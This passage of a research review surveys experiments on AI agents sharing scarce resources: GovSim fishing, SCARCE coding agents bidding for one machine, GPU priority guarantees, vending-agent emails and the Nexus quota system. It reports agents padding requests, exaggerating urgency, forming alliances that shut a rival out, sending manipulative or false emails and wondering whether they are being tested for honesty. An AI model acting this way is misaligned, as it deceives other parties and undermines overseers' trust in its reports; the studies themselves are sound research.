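These agents could not hoard, because they could not keep a unit for later, ask for more than one unit or job per request, or reserve the next round's capacity. High overload rates therefore show contention, meaning that too many agents want the same thing at once. They are not direct evidence about whether the same models would build up private stocks.

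The incentives differ too. In the bar game, an agent lost a point by staying out when there was room, even if it had no use for the resource, whereas a shop that orders too much pays to store the excess. An overload in the game also ends with the round, while a stockpile can deprive others of stock for months.

The experiments are relevant to the timing of requests. Like the supermarket employees in Shanghai, the agents that rushed to server A were all responding to accurate information at the same time. But the employees could keep the goods they ordered early.

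### Counts, random draws and assigned shares

Telling agents how many competitors they had did not make them spread out across servers. Haiku chose server A in every decision in 48 groups, whether or not it was told that nine agents remained. When Luna was told the number, it chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with the other.

Asking agents to consider what others will do can make crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads, on which a trip took 60 minutes if traffic divided evenly. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents avoided it and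 the average rose to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved more than an hour by switching alone. Groups of people who read the same warning stayed close to an even split. The warning did harm mainly because every agent received it. In a smaller group of 20 agents, trips averaged only 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest saw plain travel times.

Random numbers work the same way, by giving each agent something different to act on. In the server study, Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group received either the same number or a different number each. The table shows how many of the eight possible jobs they completed.

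| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often with shared and with different numbers, so the improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. In a related test, Sol chose B only when its number was 0.7 or higher, so agents sharing a number could all choose the same server. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers. Private numbers did not help the stronger model in Chong and colleagues' game either, where few choices seemed to depend on them.

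Agents use a random number more reliably when they also know what share of the group should act. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent in a group of four decided separately whether to take part in a task, and the target was for one-third of agents to do so. When each agent had its own random number, three models took part exactly when the number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers. When the four agents shared one identification code, 91 percent of the groups using the Sol model chose unanimously, compared with the 19 percent expected if the agents had decided independently. Mixing models might not prevent this, since Sol and two Gemini models agreed in more than 90 percent of cases when they saw the same codes.

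A rule that directs only some of the agents can reduce the number of jobs completed. In the server study, one rule sent agents that drew a number below 0.22 to B, about two of the nine on average, and let the others choose freely. Haiku's completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.33 because the other agents all kept choosing A. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of its free agents also chose B. A complete rule also told the remaining agents to choose A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and each completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied from group to group. Luna did no better with the complete rule than with the partial one.

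An allocator that knows who is in the group can do better by assigning the places itself. Assigning seven named agents to A and two to B would complete eight jobs every time. Four agents that share two units could take turns in pairs, which would prevent overload and waste as long as every agent always used its turn. Each would receive a unit in half the rounds, compared with a quarter under the random baseline.

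Every agent in the bar and server experiments had the same reason to want a unit or a completed job, so the experiments do not test such a schedule when needs differ. An agent that did not need its turn would leave a unit idle unless it could pass the turn to another agent.

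## AI agents negotiating for a shared machine or stock

Agents that cannot communicate can avoid crowding only by chance or by following a rule given to them beforehand. If they can talk, they may also agree on shares and trade favors, but they gain new ways to mislead rivals or shut them out.

### Fishing from a common lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a natural resource for up to 12 months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

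The five agents can each take 10 tons of fish every month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 remain and grow to only 80. After the second month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, and the agents catch the last fish in the third month. Each has then caught 32 tons, when it could have caught 120 over the year.

The researchers ran most models 15 times, five in each of three mathematically equivalent versions. GPT-4o, the most successful, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the other models never kept it going that long, and many emptied the lake in the first month.

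When Piatti and colleagues prevented discussion among the four best models, overuse rose by about 22 percent. Groups lasted four months longer on average when the researchers reminded agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The reminder was meant to make agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, but it also included the sustainable limit. It may have helped mainly because agents no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

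The agreements were fragile because an agent that broke one risked only complaints. In another test, a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The success rate fell from 8 in 15 runs to 5 in 15. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. A software-enforced limit of 10 tons per agent would have kept the lake full regardless of what the agents said to each other.

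Newer experiments have produced better results, at least when supplies are ample. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 each sustained a similar resource for 12 rounds in all five of their runs. GPT-4o had managed this only about half the time in GovSim, so some of the improvement probably comes from differences between the games. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version in which agents can also write and vote on laws. The two smallest models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, succeeded in every run when the resource was abundant and in none when it was severely scarce, so success with plentiful supplies doesn't reliably predict how agents will behave in a shortage.

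### Five coding agents and one computer

Sharing was the whole task in GovSim, but coding agents have other work to do and sometimes share computers badly while doing it. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of agents that kept shared files locked for too long, a simple form of hoarding, and of agents that shut down another program to free a resource.

In one set of experiments, five agents each had to rebuild a different program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. They could run that copy, and compile and test their own code, only on one shared machine that served one agent at a time. Each agent normally had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and worked on up to four tasks in a row. Time spent waiting for the machine counted toward the deadline, but time spent negotiating did not.

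A round of negotiation had four steps:

1. Each agent that wanted the machine declared the position it wanted in the queue, the number of seconds it wanted and a bid in credits.
2. It gave reasons for its request.
3. It could exchange private messages with the other agents.
4. It voted for a complete schedule, and the scheduling software combined the votes.

The researchers told the agents to rank requests mainly by bid. They also capped the length of each request, so no agent could reserve the machine for the whole session. They gave the agents no rule for ties or for cases where the highest bidder could easily wait.

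### Rules and favors

The agents filled those gaps themselves. Kumar and colleagues used language models to label more than 1,500 records of negotiations by eight models. The table shows, for five of those models, the percentage of rounds in the first task in which agents used each rule or tactic.

| Rule or tactic | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
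| Shortest job first | 44 | 32 | 26 | 14 | 29 |
| Nearest deadline first | 3 | 30 | 18 | 2 | 19 |
| Order of arrival | 6 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| Returning favors | 19 | 13 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Forming alliances | 14 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Using an alliance to exclude others | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five models used familiar scheduling rules, but only the three larger, recent ones traded favors or formed alliances. In one run, two GLM-5.3 agents each bid 350 credits for 240 seconds. One had given way in an earlier tie, and the other had promised to support it in the next. The agent that made the promise initially argued for going ahead anyway, then voted to let its partner go first.

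Such promises depended on memory. When GLM-5.3 agents could not remember earlier rounds, the share of rounds with returned favors fell from 18 percent to zero, and the share with new alliances from 27 percent to zero. This suggests that the promises were more than polite phrases, since agents made them only when a partner could repay them later. Late in a run, however, agents often abandoned their arrangements and tried to outbid one another.

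When agents could change their bids during a negotiation, they relied more on rules over time. The share of cases in which they made or cited a rule rose from 33 percent in the first task to 73 percent in the third. With fixed bids, it fell from 48 to 37 percent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rebidding brought little benefit, so agents turned to rules they had already settled.

### Whether agents overstated their needs

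Kumar and colleagues do not report how often agents asked for more time than they needed or exaggerated their urgency, though their records contain some evidence. Measuring this would require comparing each request with the time the job took.

Requests for queue position inflated immediately. In an early round, all five GLM-5.3 agents asked to go first and wanted the same 120 seconds, so only their bids distinguished them. The requested position had stopped being useful for ranking agents, much as an A-1 rating stopped distinguishing urgent orders in wartime factories. An Opus 5 agent explained to a rival that agents could name any position without giving anything up, so if doing so earned priority, everyone should write 1.

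Requested times also grew from task to task. One agent noted that jobs routinely finished in a fraction of the time reserved for them, which suggests that agents padded their requests. Padding did less harm here than it would in a stockroom, because the next agent could start as soon as the machine was free, and agents often promised to release it early. But padding could still make a rival lose its turn, since agents used the reserved times to decide who could wait.

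A round among three GLM-5.2 agents shows how much can depend on the length of a request.

| Agent | Bid | Seconds wanted | Seconds left before its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 3 | 300 | 200 | About 538 |
| Worker 4 | 250 | 175 | 175.7 |
| Worker 5 | 250 | 90 | 244.8 |

Worker 4 requested 175 seconds and said that any position but the first would end its task. Worker 3, the highest bidder, accepted this and voted to put Worker 4 first. But Worker 5 would then have to wait 175 seconds and could not finish its own 90-second turn in time. If Worker 4 had asked for 85 seconds, Worker 5 could have gone first and all three would have had a turn. Worker 4 may have needed the full 175 seconds to write and compile its program, but the others couldn't tell. An agent in its position can always make its need look urgent by requesting nearly all the time it has left.

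The researchers had told the agents to keep their remaining time private. Several disclosed it anyway when it supported their case, and their rivals could not check it.

### What the bids revealed

A high bid used up credits, unlike a request for first place. Kumar and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 agents deadlines ranging from 10 to 25 minutes to see whether their bids reflected urgency.

| Task | Average bid, little time left | Average bid, ample time left | Seconds wanted, little time left | Seconds wanted, ample time left |
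|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 | 92 | 70 |
| Second | 131 | 39 | 78 | 72 |
| Third | 70 | 225 | 70 | 131 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 | 89 | 125 |

In the first two tasks, agents in a hurry bid two to three times as much as the others, so ranking by bid would have served them first. In the third task, it would have served them last. The researchers think agents close to their deadlines had learned to recognize when they could no longer finish, and stopped competing. That would be a sensible use of the machine, but a low bid could then come from either an agent with plenty of time or one that had given up.

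Some agents with no time left bid nothing and said so. This looks honest, but GLM-5.3 agents sometimes wondered in their private reasoning whether they were being tested for honesty. They may behave less reliably when nothing suggests a test.

Winning bids also rose. With fixed bids, the median winning bid went from 350 to 625 credits between the first and last quarters of a run for GLM-5.3, from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3 and from 750 to 1,000 for Luna. Agents had 1,000 credits for each task, so Luna's typical winner was by then bidding its whole budget on one round. Participants in food banks' credit systems can save credits for later needs, but these agents appear to have received a new budget with each task, which left them little reason to save. In one late round, two of the four Kimi K3 agents bid 1,000, and the group had to use job lengths and deadlines to choose between them.

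Extra credits helped some agents more than others. An agent with 500 extra credits won first place in 34 percent of the rounds it entered when it ran on GLM-5.3, and in 73 percent when it ran on Luna. The GLM-5.3 agent spent heavily at the start and won only 11 percent of rounds once its budget was nearly gone. Credits reflect need only if budgets are fair and agents spend sensibly, and neither is guaranteed here.

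### No finished programs

No agent completed its program in the first task, whichever model it used. Even the best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5 percent of these programs. Kumar and colleagues recorded partial progress and missed deadlines, but they did not establish whether trading favors or forming alliances helped agents make more progress or miss fewer deadlines. They also did not compare these agents with a group under a central scheduler.

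The agents' complaints don't prove that how they shared the machine caused their failures. One GLM-5.2 agent blamed its failure on deals to take turns and late positions in the queue, after it had spent more than 1,000 seconds waiting. But any fair schedule would have involved a long wait. When five agents share one machine equally for 25 minutes, each gets only about 300 seconds and spends the other 1,200 waiting or working without it.

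### Paid priority for a graphics processor

Agents in SCARCE used bids to buy better places for themselves. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that let an agent buy a better place only for another agent.

Three agents, A, B and C, shared one graphics processor (GPU) and queued in that order. Each had a job with a 6-hour first stage and a 4-hour second stage, and went to the back of the queue after each stage. The first 20 hours of GPU time cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower price, and received $500 when it finished that stage. The second stage cost $120 at the lower price but $600 at the higher one, which was more than an agent could pay.

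After finishing a stage, an agent could "guarantee" one of the others, which moved that agent to the front of the queue. The guarantee was free in one condition and cost $80 in the other. The agents had instructions to act selfishly and maximize profit.

In four of six trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage. It never chose B, because B was already next in line and a guarantee would have changed nothing. Instead, A moved C ahead of B, sometimes to gain an ally and sometimes only to unsettle its competitors at no loss to itself. C often did the same for A. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to alternate until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B completed nothing.

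Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the six trials had each fee or how many ended with B shut out. They report that C returned A's favor in four trials and guaranteed B in the other two, but A had guaranteed C in only four. If the count for A is right, the alliance formed in at most four trials, and the complete takeover happened in only some of those. Six trials are enough to show that such a coalition can arise, but too few to estimate reliably how often it does.

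It is also unclear whether the coalition wasted capacity. Huang and colleagues tested two fees but did not test a queue without guarantees, though its result can be worked out from the rules.

| Rule | Stages completed in the 20 cheap hours | Agents that finish their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain queue | A, B and C each finish stage 1, and 2 hours remain | None |
| Free guarantees, A and C allied | A and C each finish both stages | A and C |
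| Guarantees at $80, A and C briefly allied | A finishes both stages and C finishes stage 1 | A |

Finishing all three jobs would take 30 cheap hours, more than were available, so at most two agents could finish. The alliance got two jobs finished, while the plain queue would have divided the machine fairly and left all three unfinished. The $80 fee weakened the alliance, because A had no reason to pay for C's last stage once its own job was done. That left C unable to finish, and B still could not finish either.

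The harm was that B had no chance to be one of the two, solely because of its place in the queue. A and B could have done equally well by waiting for B's first stage and then guaranteeing each other. If every job is equally valuable, an allocator could get the same output more fairly by drawing two agents at random and giving each 10 hours.

### Misleading messages from agents short of stock

Unlike GPU time or a turn on the coding machine, stock can be stored for later, and agents in a simulated vending business had reason to worry about running out of it.

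*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulations, each covering one year. Typically, four agents ran vending machines in the same place and competed for the same customers. They bought goods from outside suppliers and could also transfer goods or money to one another. Each agent's score was its own profit, and its instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

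The researchers classed 12.6 percent of the emails as "misaligned", a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. An agent's emails were more likely to be misaligned when its inventory was in the lowest quarter of the range for that simulation (odds ratio 1.58, 95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 12 percent of emails were misaligned at normal stock levels, this odds ratio would correspond to about 18 percent at low stock levels.

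The result weakened when other models did the classifying. The main classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Emails counted as misaligned | Odds ratio for low inventory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| Main classifier, comparing each agent with itself | 1.51 | 1.02–2.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as classifier | 1.36 | 0.94–1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra as classifier | 1.31 | 0.90–1.92 |
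| Only emails that all three models flagged | 1.10 | 0.71–1.70 |

The last three intervals include 1, the value for no association. The estimate also fell to 1.17 when the researchers used only emails sent before the first agent left the simulation, although that left 371 emails and a very wide interval. However, the association remained statistically significant when at least two of the three models had to agree. Low stock and misleading messages probably go together, but the link may be weaker than the headline figure.

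Li and colleagues suggest that agents short of stock may mislead others to obtain goods, or may be so busy with their problems that they fail to check facts before writing. They say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

One of their exploratory results favors the first explanation. Low inventory had almost no association with false factual claims (odds ratio 1.07) but a strong one with manipulation (8.61). Carelessness should mainly produce false statements. The researchers' definition of manipulation includes invented urgency and unfair terms presented as generous, which are more useful for getting goods from a rival. However, the interval for manipulation runs from 2.60 to 39.15, so the estimate is based on few cases, and the researchers don't report invented urgency separately.

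There is little sign that agents lied about how much stock they had. About 85 percent of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries, so fewer than 40 could have been about current stock. The study is therefore better evidence that scarcity goes with pressure tactics than that scarcity leads agents to misreport their stock.

An agent that had recently received a misleading message from a rival also had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This result held up better under the researchers' checks, so an agent can start to mislead others without being short of anything itself. Falling revenue had no clear association with misleading messages, but too few emails had revenue data to rule one out.

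### Limits enforced outside the agents

An allocator can avoid relying on what agents say by limiting what they can take. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, used this approach when they had AI agents turn 1,000 research papers into runnable experiments on a shared pool of computers. A component called Nexus stood between the agents and the machines. It checked every job against four limits:

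- the total GPU time available for that paper
- the amount of computing capacity the agent could hold at once
- the kinds of machine it could use
- the time that any single job could run.

Nexus rejected requests that exceeded a limit, even when an agent described its work as urgent. The researchers reasoned that telling an agent to be careful is not enough to keep it within its budget. They also wanted to stop one agent's heavy use from changing the conditions for the others.

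Nexus also let agents release machines early. At set intervals during a long job, it woke the responsible agent and showed it the latest results, so the agent could cancel a run that was clearly failing. If the agent didn't answer, the job continued. This meant a missed message didn't end a good run, but a useless run could also occupy its machine until the time limit.

Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours. The median paper used 0.4 and the average was about 2.3, so agents did not run jobs just to use up their quotas. Unlike a steel allotment in the Second World War, the quota capped use without reserving capacity, so unused hours stayed available to everyone. But Lu and colleagues selected papers partly because reproducing them took few resources, so low use may reflect small needs, and the 70-hour limit can have constrained few of the papers. The limit on simultaneous use may have mattered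 more, but Lu and colleagues do not report how often Nexus rejected a request.

### Which protocols have faced a comparison

A quota can also work badly if the allocator doesn't know what the jobs require. In the GPU experiment, equal shares of the 20 cheap hours would give each agent 6 hours and 40 minutes. All three could complete the first stage but none the second, the same failure as under the plain queue. Giving two agents 10 hours each would finish two jobs, but the allocator would have to know that a job takes 10 hours and that a partial one is worthless. Agents often know such things before the allocator does, which is the best argument for letting them negotiate.

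The two approaches can also be combined. SCARCE set an external limit on the length of each request and let the agents decide the order. The limit prevented any one agent from taking the whole session, but it could not stop an alliance from excluding others or an agent from exaggerating its urgency.

| Protocol | Alternative tested | Effect on the shared result |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion between harvests (Piatti and colleagues) | The same game without discussion | Less overuse with discussion, among the four best models |
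| Bids, private messages and votes (Kumar and colleagues) | Different memories, budgets, deadlines and bidding rules, but no central scheduler | Unknown |
| Priority guarantees (Huang and colleagues) | A free guarantee and one at $80, but no plain queue | Fewer takeovers with the fee, but also fewer finished jobs |
| Quotas outside the agents (Lu and colleagues) | None reported | Unknown |

Only discussion has been compared directly with its absence, in GovSim with models from 2024. Nexus is a working system, but its claimed benefits over negotiation or a simple queue still rest on arguments about its design. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, watching agents more closely when their stock is low or a rival has recently misled them, and requiring agents to check facts before they send a message. Fact-checking may help less than it seems, because agents in their study had often looked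 at the relevant payment records within the past day and still made false claims about them.
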